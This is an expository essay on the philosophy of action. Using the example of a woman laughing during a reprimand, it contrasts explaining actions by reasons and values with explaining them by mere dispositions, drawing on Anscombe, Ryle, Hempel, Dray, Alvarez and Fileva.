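# Explaining action by reasons and values or by mere behavioural tendencies

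## Two kinds of answer to "Why did she do that?"

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to you. Much of it concerns the everyday question "Why did she do that?" People sometimes answer by citing a tendency ("she is giggly", "he dawdles") and sometimes by citing what the person saw as a reason for the action ("she wanted to defend her friend, and loyalty matters to her"). Both kinds of answer are common, and both can be true of the same person. Philosophers disagree about how they are related and whether a tendency alone can ever make an action understandable.

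Suppose Ana laughs in a meeting when her manager reprimands a colleague in front of the team. One onlooker says Ana laughed because she is giggly and laughs easily at most things, even in tense moments. Another says Ana laughed to embarrass the manager, because the colleague is her friend and loyalty to him matters to her.

The two explanations support different predictions. If Ana is giggly, she will probably laugh in the next tense meeting too, whoever is in trouble, and at weak jokes, and on the phone. She will laugh even when it does her friend no good. If she laughed out of loyalty, she would stop as soon as she saw that laughing was making things worse for him. She might also help him in other ways, such as disputing the facts or writing to the manager afterwards, and she might well stay silent while the manager reprimanded someone she hardly knew. Giggliness therefore predicts one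 sort of behaviour across many settings, while loyalty predicts many sorts of behaviour in settings where a friend needs support. Either prediction could be wrong, as when a loyal friend loses her nerve.

The two answers also lead to different conversations with Ana. Someone who thinks she is giggly can ask whether this happens often and whether she could have held it in, but it would be odd to ask what good she thought the giggle would do. If she laughed out of loyalty, that question makes sense, and so does asking whether her friend wanted that kind of help, whether he deserved the reprimand, and whether she would do the same for a friend who was plainly in the wrong. Ana may concede that she had the facts wrong or that laughing was a poor way to help, whereas a fit of giggles involves no such judgement for her to take back.

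Each explanation leaves something out. In *Two Senses of “Why”*, Fileva imagines a man who asks why his co-worker Jill always frowns at him and learns that she frowns at everybody, including baristas. He now knows that her hostility has nothing to do with him, and he may not care to know more, but he still doesn't know why she frowns. If "She is giggly" means only that Ana often giggles, it has the same limits. It lowers the likelihood that this meeting was special, but doesn't explain why Ana laughs where her neighbour does not.

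The loyalty explanation fills a different gap. Ana also had a reason to keep quiet, since the manager decides on her promotion, and another friend of the same colleague might have kept quiet for that reason. Fileva distinguishes two things a person may want to know in asking "why": what the agent's reasons were, and why she acted on those reasons when she had others. "He was humiliating my friend" answers the first question, and it may satisfy Ana completely. But an interpreter still doesn't know why the humiliation moved her and the promotion did not. "Because she is loyal" explains this, and Fileva thinks that providing this kind of explanation is the main reason people mention character.

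### Action and mere behaviour

The two onlookers may not be explaining the same sort of thing. A giggle can be involuntary, like a hiccup, and in that case Ana did not act in the sense that interests philosophers of action. The best-known test for the difference comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She proposed that intentional actions are those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why ...", namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social" because it starts from what one person can ask another rather than from mental states.

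This sense of "Why?" is hard to specify because people also use the word to ask for causes. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" is a good answer to a why-question, but it gives no reason for knocking over the cup. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* sets out three circumstances in which the question, in Anscombe's sense, does not apply.

- The agent did not know that she was doing the thing. Singh's example is a man who sprays his lawn with grass killer in the belief that it is weed killer. Asked why he is spraying grass killer, he can only be surprised.
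- The movement was involuntary. Anscombe mentions the jerk that sometimes runs through the whole body as one falls asleep. The sleeper knows of it without having to look, but she had no purpose in it.
- The answer gives only evidence or a cause. Suppose someone says that she will go for a run. If she backs this up with evidence that she will, she has made a prediction. If she says what makes a run worthwhile, she has expressed an intention.

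Ana could reply in any of these ways. She would reject the question by saying "Was I laughing?", "I couldn't help it" or "It was the way his voice cracked", the last of which reports what set her off. She would accept the question and answer it by saying "He was tearing into my friend over nothing". The giggliness explanation fits most naturally with a laugh that was not intentional, but a giggly person can also laugh on purpose.

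The test applies to what someone does under a particular description. In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down, and in doing so works a pump, refills the water supply of a house and poisons the people who live there. He may do some of these things intentionally and others not. Likewise, Ana laughed, interrupted the manager and embarrassed him. She embarrassed him even if she merely giggled, so the onlookers can agree about everything that happened in the room and still disagree about whether she embarrassed him intentionally.

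Finding out what Ana knew is not enough either. Anscombe supposes that the man at the pump knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. On her account, this answer would not mark the poisoning as intentional, but she immediately asks whether a man can settle what his intentions were just by saying so. Ana might know that her giggling embarrassed the manager without having laughed in order to embarrass him, but she could also be lying if she said this.

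Ana could also reply, "No particular reason, I just felt like it." Anscombe holds that this reply accepts the question, just as "none" is a proper answer when someone is asked how much money is in their pocket. Singh concludes that, for Anscombe, acting intentionally is necessary but not sufficient for acting for a reason. Ana may therefore have laughed on purpose but for no reason, a possibility neither onlooker has described. But Anscombe adds that the reply does not always make sense, because sometimes others cannot understand the person who gives it. It makes sense for humming or doodling. If Ana spent a year working to humiliate her manager and said she had no particular reason, her colleagues would not understand her.

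The boundary between action and mere behaviour is also blurred in places. Anscombe thought that "I put it down because he told me to" falls somewhere between citing a cause and citing a reason. Laughter is a good candidate for a mixed case. Ana's giggle may start as a spasm, but then she notices the manager turning red and lets it run on, louder than it needs to be. The laugh begins as something that happens to her and becomes something she does, so a single explanation for all of it would be wrong about part of it.

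### Explanatory, motivating and normative reasons

So far "reason" has had its loose, everyday meaning, but the word has at least three uses that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes them by the questions they answer.

A *normative reason* is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action. A *motivating reason* is the consideration in the light of which the agent acted, whether or not it was a good one. An *explanatory reason* is any fact that explains why something happened, including facts that the agent never considered. (Some philosophers reserve this last term for reasons of the agent's own. The broad use, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* also record, is the more convenient one here, because it takes in tendencies.)

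The same consideration can play more than one of these roles. That a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity may be both a good reason for a finance minister to introduce it and her reason for doing so. If she instead introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, her reason does not count in favour of the tax.

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, all three kinds of reason differ. Iago persuades Othello that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. His motivating reason is that she has been unfaithful, which is false. It is true that he *believes* she has been unfaithful, and this explains the killing, so it is an explanatory reason. There is no normative reason for the killing, since Desdemona is faithful and it is very doubtful that infidelity could favour murder anyway. When Othello deliberates, he considers Desdemona's conduct rather than facts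 about his own beliefs. Such considerations have led most philosophers to give up the view that motivating reasons are mental states, although they still dispute whether a falsehood such as Desdemona's infidelity is a reason or only an apparent one.

The same distinctions apply to Ana. Suppose she wrongly thinks the manager is blaming her friend for the manager's own mistake. Her motivating reason is the injustice as she sees it. The explanatory reasons include her belief in the injustice, and perhaps the two glasses of wine she had at lunch, which she didn't consider when she acted. The normative reasons may all favour silence, if her friend only wanted the scene to end. Giggliness can be an explanatory reason but is hardly ever a motivating one, because people who giggle don't treat being giggly as a reason to giggle.

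On this usage, neither Ana's aim of embarrassing the manager nor her loyalty is a motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes goals, desires and emotions because, although they motivate people, they are not considerations in the light of which people act. "She did it out of loyalty" is therefore shorthand. The full explanation includes a consideration (he is humiliating my friend), a goal (to embarrass him) and something Ana cares about, which makes the consideration matter to her.

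Philosophers have long disputed whether such an explanation is causal. Anscombe denied that it is. In her view, citing a motive such as friendship *interprets* an action by asking others to see it in a certain light. The American philosopher Donald Davidson replied in 1963 that reasons do explain actions by causing them. He argued from cases in which someone has more than one reason. A person may have two reasons to vacuum the house early, that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, yet act on only one of them. Similarly, Ana might have an old grudge against the manager as well as a friend to defend. A causalist can say that she laughed for her friend's sake if that reason, and not the grudge, produced the laugh. Anscombe's followers have the real burden of explaining the difference another way. But the contrast between Ana's two onlookers does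 not depend on how this dispute is resolved, since causalists also distinguish reasons from mere causes.

### Dispositions, traits and values

A *disposition* is a property defined by what the person or thing that has it tends to do in certain conditions. A glass is fragile if it tends to break when struck, even if it never breaks. Gilbert Ryle took character traits to be nothing more than dispositions to behave. Dispositions differ in whether they respond to reasons. Giggliness, as the first onlooker means it, is a *mere tendency*, because Ana's giggling does not vary with what she has reason to do. Loyalty is a *reason-responsive disposition*, a disposition to notice considerations of a certain kind and act on them, so a loyal person's behaviour changes when those considerations change.

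A *character trait* is a lasting feature of a person that people cite to explain her conduct. According to Fileva, traits are generally linked to particular kinds of reason. A man who gives his supervisor a birthday card may do so because he is kind or because he is obsequious. The card is the same in both cases, so which trait he has shown depends on what moved him. Fileva allows exceptions, such as nervousness. A person who searches her bag nervously has a reason to search it but none to do it nervously. Giggliness seems to be another exception. Ana might answer a question because she wants to be helpful, and giggle throughout for no reason.

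To *value* something is to treat it as worth having, doing or protecting, in a way that guides choice, feeling and deliberation. If Ana is loyal, she values her friendship, and this should affect more than her behaviour in meetings. For example, she would feel bad about letting her friend down and would take his troubles into account when deciding what to do.

Ana's laugh raises some general questions. One is how the two explanations differ, given that loyalty and giggliness are both dispositions and both can support good predictions. Another is whether an action can be *intelligible* without reference to values. An action is intelligible when others can see what point the agent saw in it. Seeing this takes more than predicting the action, but it doesn't require approving of it. Philosophers who accept the "guise of the good", the thesis that whoever acts for a reason sees something good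 in the action, will say that intelligibility requires reference to values of some kind. Others think that wanting to do the thing is enough.

The third question is how an observer can tell which explanation is true. A single laugh is not enough evidence. Ana's own account is evidence too, but people misjudge their own motives. Fileva describes a politician who sincerely believes that she seeks office out of duty but in fact enjoys power over others. It would be more useful to watch Ana in a situation where the two explanations yield different predictions, such as when the manager next reprimands somebody Ana has never met.

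## What an explanation by disposition tells us

Both onlookers explain Ana's laugh by citing a disposition. The best-known account of what such an explanation tells us is in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle thought much of our talk about minds describes what people are inclined to do, and he rejected the idea that the mind is a hidden place where private events cause what the body does.

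On his account, someone who calls a glass brittle is saying that it would shatter if something struck it, not reporting anything that is happening to it. Such "if" sentences are *conditionals*, and we assert many of them at once when we call a man vain. We imply that he would talk a lot about himself, seek out eminent people, reject criticism and avoid conversations about the merits of others. He would also daydream about his successes, and his heart would sink if somebody important forgot his name.

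Ryle then separates two senses of "because". The glass broke because a stone hit it, and it broke because it was brittle. The first explanation reports an event that caused the breakage, while the second states something like a law about this glass. "He boasted from vanity" is an explanation of the second kind. Ryle takes it to mean roughly that the man boasted on meeting a stranger, and that whenever he sees a chance of winning admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. A disposition cannot explain the timing of an action. Giggliness does not explain why Ana laughed at that moment and not five minutes earlier, just as brittleness does not explain why the glass broke at ten o'clock. To explain the timing, we need an event, such as the manager raising his voice.

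Ryle attacked the view that a vain man boasts because he feels an impulse of vanity. He replies that there is no such feeling, and that if there were, vain people would be the first to know that they were vain, but they are usually the last. On that view, a student with a strong interest in symbolic logic would need frequent, acute pangs of interest, which would distract him from the logic, and nobody else could discover that a pang had caused him to open his book. Yet people do discover one another's motives, by looking at how a person behaves more widely. Suppose a man leaves a well-paid post for a humble government job, either from patriotism or to escape military service. Ryle would ask whether the man is generally timid and averse to regimentation, or whether he cares little for money and would give up anything to help win the war. The man's feelings are weak evidence, since a sentimental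 patriot can be moved by a parade and still avoid marching in one.

These arguments work well against the idea that motives are feelings. They work less well against the idea that the man boasts because he wants admiration and believes boasting will win it, since people can want things without feeling a pang. Davidson, defending the view that wants and beliefs cause actions, pointed out that Ryle's own account of the boasting mentions what the man is after and what he thinks will get it.

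### Single-track and multi-track dispositions

Brittleness is a *single-track* disposition, because brittle things show it in more or less one way. Ryle puts reflexes and simple habits, such as pipe-smoking, in the same class. Most traits that interest us in people are *multi-track*. Ryle says Jane Austen had to show the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* acting, speaking, thinking and feeling in a thousand different situations to convey her particular kind of pride, because it was not a tendency to react in just one way.

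Giggliness is close to the single-track end of the range. Loyalty is far from it, since nobody could list in advance everything that would count as showing loyalty.

A disposition can be multi-track without responding to reasons, as Ryle's other examples show. A hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when someone taps it, hurts people who walk into it and causes a ball to bounce. Hardness therefore has many tracks but does not respond to reasons. Similarly, a giggler could titter, snort or shake silently without being any more sensitive to what would help her friend.

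Another of Ryle's contrasts comes closer. In a pure habit, each performance is a copy of the one before. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, by contrast, economises on effort, tests what is in front of him and avoids repeating his mistakes, so each step depends on what he has learned from earlier ones. If Ana is acting from loyalty, her behaviour should adjust in the same way. But adjustment is still a matter of how she behaves, and Fileva objects that Ryle's account leaves out the reasons that make one trait kindness and another obsequiousness.

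### The dormitive virtue

Explanations by disposition have had a bad reputation since Molière mocked them. At the end of his play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree delights his examiners by explaining that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep.

The answer is empty because the examiners already knew that opium has this power and were asking what gives it that power. The same words can inform someone who asks a different question. Suppose a nurse wants to know why a patient fell asleep at noon, and a doctor tells her that his drink contained something with a dormitive virtue. She learns that he did not fall asleep by chance and that she need not look for another explanation, such as a bad night. She also learns that anyone else who drinks from the same jug is likely to fall asleep.

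"Because she is giggly" is likewise a useless answer to "Why does Ana giggle so much?" but a reasonable answer to "Why did she laugh just then?" From the second answer we learn that the laugh probably wasn't a fluke, such as tea going down the wrong way, or caused by something special to this meeting, and that it is part of the same pattern as last week's giggling on the phone. "Because she is loyal" can be just as empty when the question is "Why does she always stand up for her friends?" So whether an answer is empty depends on what the questioner already knows, and emptiness does not distinguish mere tendencies from dispositions that respond to reasons.

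To rule out chance, an observer needs evidence from beyond the single act. Ryle imagines a soldier who hits the bull's eye. Whether this was luck or skill depends on how he shoots when the wind picks up or the target moves, and on whether he can advise the man next to him. Ryle also describes a drunk chess player who makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators will call it luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he cannot say what the move was for. Similarly, the first onlooker has explained something about Ana's laugh in the meeting if she has seen Ana giggle through a dozen other meetings, but has only renamed it if that laugh is her only evidence that Ana is giggly.

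An explanation by disposition can also help an investigator decide where to look next. Saying that opium has a "dormitive virtue" places the source of the sleep in the opium, where nineteenth-century chemists found morphine. It is less obvious what the equivalent discovery about Ana would be.

### How character traits differ from fragility

On the standard account, a physical disposition such as fragility has four features. It is directed at a particular kind of outcome. A vase's fragility is much more closely connected with breaking than with catching fire or, in an example from Anjum, Lie and Mumford, in *Dispositions and Ethics*, turning into a chicken. A thing can have the disposition without ever displaying it. Something has to trigger the display, such as a blow. And there is normally a *causal basis*, an underlying structure that accounts for the behaviour, such as the way the vase's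 material holds together. Philosophers dispute whether every disposition must have a causal basis, and some think that the basis alone causes the behaviour.

The connection between trigger and outcome is looser than a simple conditional suggests. A fragile glass wrapped in foam will survive a knock, and a steel cup attached to a bomb may shatter when someone taps it, although it is not fragile. Maria Alvarez, in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* (2015), reports a consensus that examples of this type defeat the simple conditional analysis of dispositions. Similarly, someone who boasts at parties because a theatre pays him satisfies many of the conditionals for vanity without being vain. Daniel Dennett's *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* defends Ryle by arguing that he never set out to define vanity in terms of inputs and outputs. That may be fair to Ryle, but it doesn't explain what the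 paid boaster lacks.

Alvarez accepts that character traits are dispositions of a kind, but she argues that they differ from fragility in important ways. For one, we can know that a vase is fragile even if it never breaks, whereas a person who has never been moved by generosity is not generous. This claim is about what generosity is, and not only about how we find out who has it. She allows that someone can have a trait without having the opportunity to act on it. A greedy man whose family locks the larder may never overeat, but he is still greedy if he regularly longs to. Someone who never acts greedily and never feels inclined to is not greedy.

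The triggers also differ. A blow makes the glass break, but we get people to act by asking, persuading or ordering them, and it seems to be up to them whether they comply. People can also resist their own inclinations. Alvarez gives the example of a person who feels every urge to run from danger but stands firm. She has the same inclinations as a coward, but she is not a coward, because she keeps them in check herself. We would judge her differently if other people had held her in place.

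The frightened person differs from the glass because she can interfere with her own disposition, and can do so for a reason. The difference is not that glasses have to break while people have a choice. Anjum and colleagues argue that no disposition guarantees its outcome, since even a properly struck match may fail to light in humid air.

The third difference concerns what underlies the disposition. An expert can tell that a vase is fragile from what it is made of. According to Alvarez, we cannot attribute character traits in this way, because they consist partly in a history of behaviour, feeling and thought. It would follow that no examination of Ana's brain could show her to be loyal if she had never done anything for a friend or felt inclined to. Loyalty may still have a basis in the brain, but finding it would not be enough. Alvarez doesn't reduce traits to regularities either. She holds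 that a trait makes some actions easier than others. A mean person, for example, has to make an effort to be generous, while a methodical person finds it easier to be methodical than a chaotic one does. This suggests that if Ana is giggly, keeping quiet took effort and she failed, whereas if she is loyal, speaking up for her friend came more easily to her than it would have to a colleague who cared less.

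The claim about manifestation is the most open to challenge. Many people would already call a recruit brave if her training had made her ready to face danger, even if she had not yet met any and seldom thought about it. Alvarez would presumably have to say that she is only disposed to become brave, but that distinction seems too fine to depend on whether she has been in a battle.

### Acting from vanity just once

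Alvarez mainly objects that Ryle confuses motives with traits. "Motive" here means something like vanity, revenge or ambition, not a motivating reason such as "he is humiliating my friend". If "he boasted from vanity" means that the man boasts whenever he sees a chance of admiration, then nobody can boast from vanity only once, but a modest man can. Anscombe had already made this objection, and one defender of Ryle replied that a law-like statement does not imply that the man boasts often. Alvarez answers that frequency does not matter, since the modest man has no disposition to boast at all.

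She gives two reasons for distinguishing motives from traits. We call people generous because generosity has moved them on enough occasions, so we must be able to identify the motive on each occasion before we can attribute the trait. People also act out of character, and then their traits are misleading evidence of what moved them. Ryle was right that character is often our best clue to a motive, but he then treated character as if it were the motive itself.

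Alvarez proposes that a motive is a familiar pattern that connects a person's aim, beliefs and action. If Jill betrayed James out of revenge, she meant to harm him because of some harm she thought he had done, and she believed that betraying him would achieve this. The pattern can fit a single act. We also learn something from the motive that we don't learn from the motivating reason alone. Alvarez describes someone who gives a patient a lethal overdose because the patient has a painful chronic illness. The motive might be compassion, if the aim is to end the pain, or greed, if the aim is to stop the cost of care from using up an inheritance.

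Ryle points out that a bird may be flying south because it is migrating or because it is a migrant. The first explanation places this flight within a larger undertaking, while the second describes what sort of bird it is. The second onlooker's explanation of Ana's laugh does both. She laughed *out of* loyalty, which could be true of someone who had let her friends down for years, and she *is* loyal, which tells us what to expect from her next time. Explaining the laugh by giggliness only describes what Ana is like, because there is no further pattern of aim and belief for the laugh to fit.

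### Dray and Hempel on rational action

If a motive can explain a single act, perhaps reasons can explain actions without any help from dispositions. The Canadian philosopher William Dray defended a view of this kind in 1957, in a book about how historians explain what people did. Dray held that to explain an action is to show that it was the appropriate thing to do, given the situation as the agent saw it. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out the pattern in three lines:

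1. Agent A was in a situation of kind C.
2. When in a situation of kind C, the thing to do is x.
3. Therefore, A did x.

Dray's target was the *covering-law model*, whose leading advocate was the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), Hempel argues that we explain an event by showing that particular facts and general laws gave us grounds to expect it. He borrows an example from John Dewey, who rinsed some glasses in hot suds, stood them upside down on a plate and saw soap bubbles grow from under the rims and then shrink back. The hot glass had warmed the air inside, making it expand, and the air contracted again as the glass cooled. The explanation needs the laws about gases to connect the temperature of the glass to the bubbles.

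A summary of past cases cannot replace a law. Hempel imagines a school board all of whose members are bald. That fact does not explain why one member, Harry Smith, is bald, because it gives us no reason to think that a new member would lose his hair. Similarly, "Ana has laughed in every meeting this month" explains little unless it is evidence that she would also have laughed in another meeting if there had been one.

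Hempel's objection to Dray does not depend on this model, however. In *Dispositional Explanation and the Covering-Law Model* (1974), he says that the real trouble is with Dray's second line. It states a norm, and a norm "cannot possibly explain why A did in fact do x". People often fail to do the appropriate thing. Suppose that laughing was the best way to help the colleague, and that Ana and another friend of his were both in a position to see this. Ana laughed and the other friend sat still. Dray's first two lines are true of both of them, so they cannot explain why Ana laughed. What we need, Hempel thinks, is a factual statement that Ana was disposed to act in accordance with the norm. His own pattern, as *Explaining the Explainers* quotes it, therefore has an extra line:

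1. A was in a situation of type C.
2. A was a rational agent.
3. In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do x.
4. Therefore, A did x.

The first line gives the circumstances, which must include A's aims and beliefs. The second attributes a disposition to A. The third is a generalisation about everyone with that disposition, which replaces Dray's norm. Together the three lines entail the fourth. In another version, Hempel writes that a rational agent will *probably* do x, so the premises only make the action likely.

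The third line is difficult to fill in for Ana, because many rational people who saw their manager humiliate a friend would think of their promotion and keep quiet rather than laugh. To make the line plausible, we have to add to the first line that Ana cared more about her friend than about the promotion. Her loyalty then counts as part of her situation, while "rational" covers only her ability to act on what she cares about. So Hempel's pattern relies on both her loyalty and her rationality, but he labels only her rationality a disposition, and she shares that with most people.

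Hempel's rationality may also be another dormitive virtue. If a rational agent is by definition someone who does the appropriate thing, the third line adds nothing to Dray's norm. Hempel tried to avoid this by treating rationality as a multi-track disposition, like being magnetic. A magnet attracts iron filings, and it also produces a current when someone moves it through a coil of wire. No definition guarantees that whatever does the first will do the second, so "this bar is magnetic" is a claim that could turn out to be false. "Ana is rational" is such a claim too, if someone who acts sensibly in one kind of case might not do so in another. But the third line must then be a true generalisation about human beings, and it is hard to find one that is also specific.

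*Explaining the Explainers* makes this point with the case of Thomas Becket, a worldly royal chancellor who took up an austere life when Henry II made him archbishop of Canterbury. People can revise or reject their policies, and they sometimes do improbable things, so it is hard to see what regularity would cover Becket's change. "Any rational agent who becomes archbishop will give up luxury" is clearly false. If we add Becket's convictions to the description of his situation, the generalisation may fit nobody else.

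Philosophers have since largely given up Hempel's model as a general theory. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, a post on Dray from the University of Turku, mentions simple counterexamples, uncertainty about what counts as a law, and how rarely people deduce anything when they explain things. Hempel's objection to Dray still stands, because it relies only on the observation that people do not always do what they should. An explanation of Ana's laugh must include some fact about Ana, namely that her friend's humiliation mattered to her and moved her to act. It need not include a law about rational agents, or even a lasting trait, since someone may respond to a reason once and never again.

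Explanation by reasons is therefore only partly dispositional. The agent must have some ability to respond to considerations, but the consideration itself also helps explain the action. Ryle describes a man digging in a ditch who says that he is looking for insect larvae. He wants to know what they live on, to test a hypothesis about ecology, which bears on a hypothesis about natural selection. Ryle compares this to bringing narrow laws under broader ones. The comparison leaves out that each of the man's answers also shows what the previous step was good for. We can bring the brittleness of glass under more and more general laws of physics without learning what the breaking was good for, and the same is true of Ana's laugh if she is merely giggly.

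## Character traits that respond to reasons and traits that do not

In *On Personality* (2004), the British philosopher Peter Goldie distinguishes character from the rest of personality. As van Hoorn explains in a review also titled *On Personality*, Goldie takes someone's personality to be all of their lasting mental traits, as opposed to passing thoughts and moods. Character is the deeper part of personality and consists of traits that respond to reasons, such as kindness. If Ana is loyal and giggly, both traits are part of her personality, but on this view only her loyalty would be part of her character.

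Goldie uses the distinction to work out what we can blame people for. In Joseph Conrad's novel *Lord Jim*, the captain of the *Patna* abandons 800 pilgrims on a ship that he thinks is about to sink. We blame him both for deserting them and for being cruel and cowardly. Goldie argues that we can be responsible for things we cannot change just by trying. We hold people responsible for racist beliefs and for envying their colleagues, for example, though they cannot drop these at will. He therefore rejects the argument that nobody is responsible for being unkind because nobody can become kinder just by trying.

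We don't reproach people for every quirk of their psychology, so he then has to say where responsibility ends. He argues that rational people are responsible only for traits that respond to reasons, and he holds that all character traits do. He contrasts human beings with the scorpion in the fable, which stings the frog carrying it across a river, although both will drown. The scorpion's stinging is a good example of a mere tendency, since even the prospect of its own death doesn't change what it does. The captain does respond to reasons, but badly, because he treats the danger to himself as a reason to leave and doesn't treat the danger to the pilgrims as a reason to stay.

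### Four accounts of character that Fileva rejects

Fileva supports the link between character and reasons with examples. A curious husband might rummage through his wife's files for a reason. A sleepwalker might do the same thing, but we would not say he did it because he is curious, since he has no reason for doing it. Fileva concludes that, in general, a trait can explain an action only if the agent acted for the kind of reason that goes with the trait. She uses this condition to test four accounts of what traits are.

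Fileva argues against the view, which she attributes to Ryle, that a trait is just a disposition to behave in certain ways. A man who does whatever he thinks will win him admiration and envy may be vain, but he may instead feel worthless and crave reassurance. A neuroscientist might even be secretly manipulating his brain. A defender of the view could exclude causes such as hypnosis and brain manipulation, but a list of exclusions would not explain what those causes have in common. Fileva also argues that people can have a trait and never show it, as when a man is secretly jealous all his life. This argument is less effective against Ryle himself, because the vain man he describes also daydreams about his successes and feels his heart sink. Ryle could say that the jealous man has the feelings of jealousy and has learned to hide them.

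The American philosopher Richard Brandt held that traits are enduring desires and aversions, which lead to action when combined with beliefs about how to satisfy them. This account distinguishes a vain man from one who feels worthless, since they want different things, and it allows for people who are secretly jealous. But a lifelong terror of heights is also an enduring aversion, and it is not part of anyone's character. A desire also doesn't determine which trait a person has. Someone who wants to dominate others may be aggressive, passive-aggressive or manipulative, depending on how she tries to do it.

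The British philosopher Bernard Williams suggested instead that character consists of the desires a person *identifies* with. Fileva considers three things this could mean: the person recognises the desire as hers, approves of it on reflection, or merely does not oppose it. The politician who seeks power while sincerely believing that she acts from duty does not recognise her desire. If she discovers it, she may disapprove of it and try to get rid of it, but she is still hungry for power until she succeeds. A compulsive hand-washer who is proud of being so clean presents the opposite problem. She identifies with her desire to wash, but she has a disorder rather than a virtue.

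Williams's view works better for loyalty. Suppose a woman decides to betray a friend for a large reward and finds that she can't go through with it. We would hesitate to call her loyal, because she now treats her attachment as an obstacle. Fileva suggests in a note that good and bad traits may differ here. Someone trying to stop being loyal may no longer count as loyal, whereas someone trying to stop being greedy can still be greedy.

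The fourth account comes from Sophia Moreau, who criticised Williams for reducing character to a set of desires. Moreau argues that a loyal person who says "I can't do that, it would be disloyal" believes that others could ask for her reasons and that she could be wrong about them, so she isn't reporting a mental block. Moreau (2005) therefore takes character to be a set of dispositions to respond to normative reasons, which she thinks do not depend on the agent's own motives.

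Fileva agrees that this is often how things look to the loyal person. But an onlooker will want to know why she sees her situation that way when a disloyal person in her position would not. Moreau can fairly reply that loyalty is a disposition to respond to certain reasons, and that the disloyal person lacks this disposition. Moreau's account has more trouble with vices. A man who enjoys humiliating waiters shows his character when he does it, but he can't be responding to a normative reason for humiliating them, because there isn't one.

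### The found wallet and the lost one

Fileva's own account builds on her two "why" questions. She thinks traits can help answer the first, about what the agent's reasons were, but are especially suited to the second, about why the agent acted on those reasons rather than others.

She imagines a man called Abe who finds a wallet containing an identity card and $200. He tracks down the owner and returns it. His reason is that the wallet belongs to someone else. But he also had a reason to keep the money, and plenty of people would have kept it without being irrational. His honesty explains why he acted on one reason and not the other.

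Now suppose that Abe has lost his own wallet, retraces his steps, sees it on the ground and picks it up. Nobody would explain this by citing a trait. Picking up the wallet was the only sensible thing to do, so there is no second question to answer. If Abe had looked at his wallet and thrown it in a bin, we would ask why, but we would suspect an illness rather than a character flaw. On Fileva's view, then, we cite traits only when the agent took one of several *rationally permissible* options, meaning options a person could take without being irrational.

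Luvisotto and Roessler, in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, discuss a similar answer to a puzzle from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Someone has good reasons to accept a job and good reasons to refuse it, and she accepts. We cite the first set of reasons to explain her choice, but we would have cited the second if she had refused. Neither set, then, seems able to explain why she accepted *rather than* refused. The philosopher Fred Schueler replied that we also know what sort of person she is. Suppose the job pays more but involves more teaching, and she is slightly avaricious. People who know her won't be surprised that she took it, because money matters more to her than to others.

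Psychologists often say that we use trait words to tell people apart. The philosopher John Doris objected that if everyone behaved honestly under strong pressure to deceive, they could all be honest, even though the word would not tell them apart. Fileva can agree, because if everybody in a town returned lost wallets, their honesty would still explain why nobody kept the money, since keeping it would still have been rational.

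The answer to the second question need not be a trait. Abe may have returned the wallet because he had just been promoted and was in a generous mood, or because he wanted to meet the beautiful woman in the photograph on the card. If he is fickle, there may be no good answer.

Fileva uses these cases to develop an account of traits. Traits usually involve a pattern of behaviour, and they also involve motivation, which she understands mainly as a matter of the person's values. Values affect which considerations strike someone as important and which of them move her to act. A loyal person and a disloyal one value different things, so they can see the same facts and act on different reasons. This is why we can cite a trait to answer both of the onlooker's questions. A craving is not a trait on this account, because a cocaine addict can crave cocaine without valuing it.

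Certain traits also require some success. A humorous person has to make people laugh, not just want to. Fileva says the same of ambition, and denies that a private who only dreams of becoming a general is ambitious. That example is doubtful, since many people would call him ambitious but unsuccessful.

### Are traits cited only when several options are rational?

A trait can explain why someone did the only rational thing, although Fileva's claim about permissible options implies that it cannot. A woman trapped on the third floor of a burning house may have to jump into a net or die. Jumping is her only rational option, but people in her position sometimes freeze. If she jumps, "she has always been brave" is a good explanation of how she managed it. Hempel's complaint against Dray applies here too, since the fact that jumping was rational does not explain why she did it.

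The claim also implies that traits cannot explain irrational actions, and one of Fileva's examples counts against this. At the start of her paper, someone asks why a man is still smoking despite his New Year's resolution, and the answer is that he is too weak-willed. If he still believes that he ought to stop, then he does not regard smoking as a permissible option. Similarly, a man who sees his own wallet across the road could believe that he ought to fetch it, yet leave it there because he can't be bothered to cross. "He is lazy" explains what he did, and it would be rash to suspect an illness.

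Fileva could reply that smoking is permissible because the pleasure is some reason to do it. But then a permissible option is just one that the agent had some reason to take, and that includes many foolish actions. A weaker claim is more plausible than the original, namely that traits explain what someone does when she has a reason to do it and something inclines her against it, whether another reason, a fear or an appetite. The woman in the burning house has to overcome her terror, and the smoker gives in to a pleasure. This claim still gives the result Fileva wants in the two wallet cases, because $200 tempts Abe to keep the stranger's wallet and nothing tempts him to leave his own.

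The weaker claim also avoids a dispute about whether acting immorally is always irrational, as some readings of Kant hold. If it is, returning the stranger's wallet is Abe's only permissible option, and on Fileva's original claim his honesty cannot explain it. She replies that immoral actions plainly need not be irrational. On the weaker claim, we can explain Abe's action by his honesty without settling the dispute, since the money is tempting either way.

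### Vices that begin in disgust

In a later paper, *Can Character Traits Be Based on Brute Psychological Facts?*, Fileva changes her mind about part of this and concludes that a character trait need not start from anything the person takes to be a reason. Some people who condemn homosexuality say they simply find it disgusting. Their disgust may be as immediate as someone else's dislike of the smell of petrol, and no argument may have produced it, but homophobia is still a vice, unlike a dislike of petrol.

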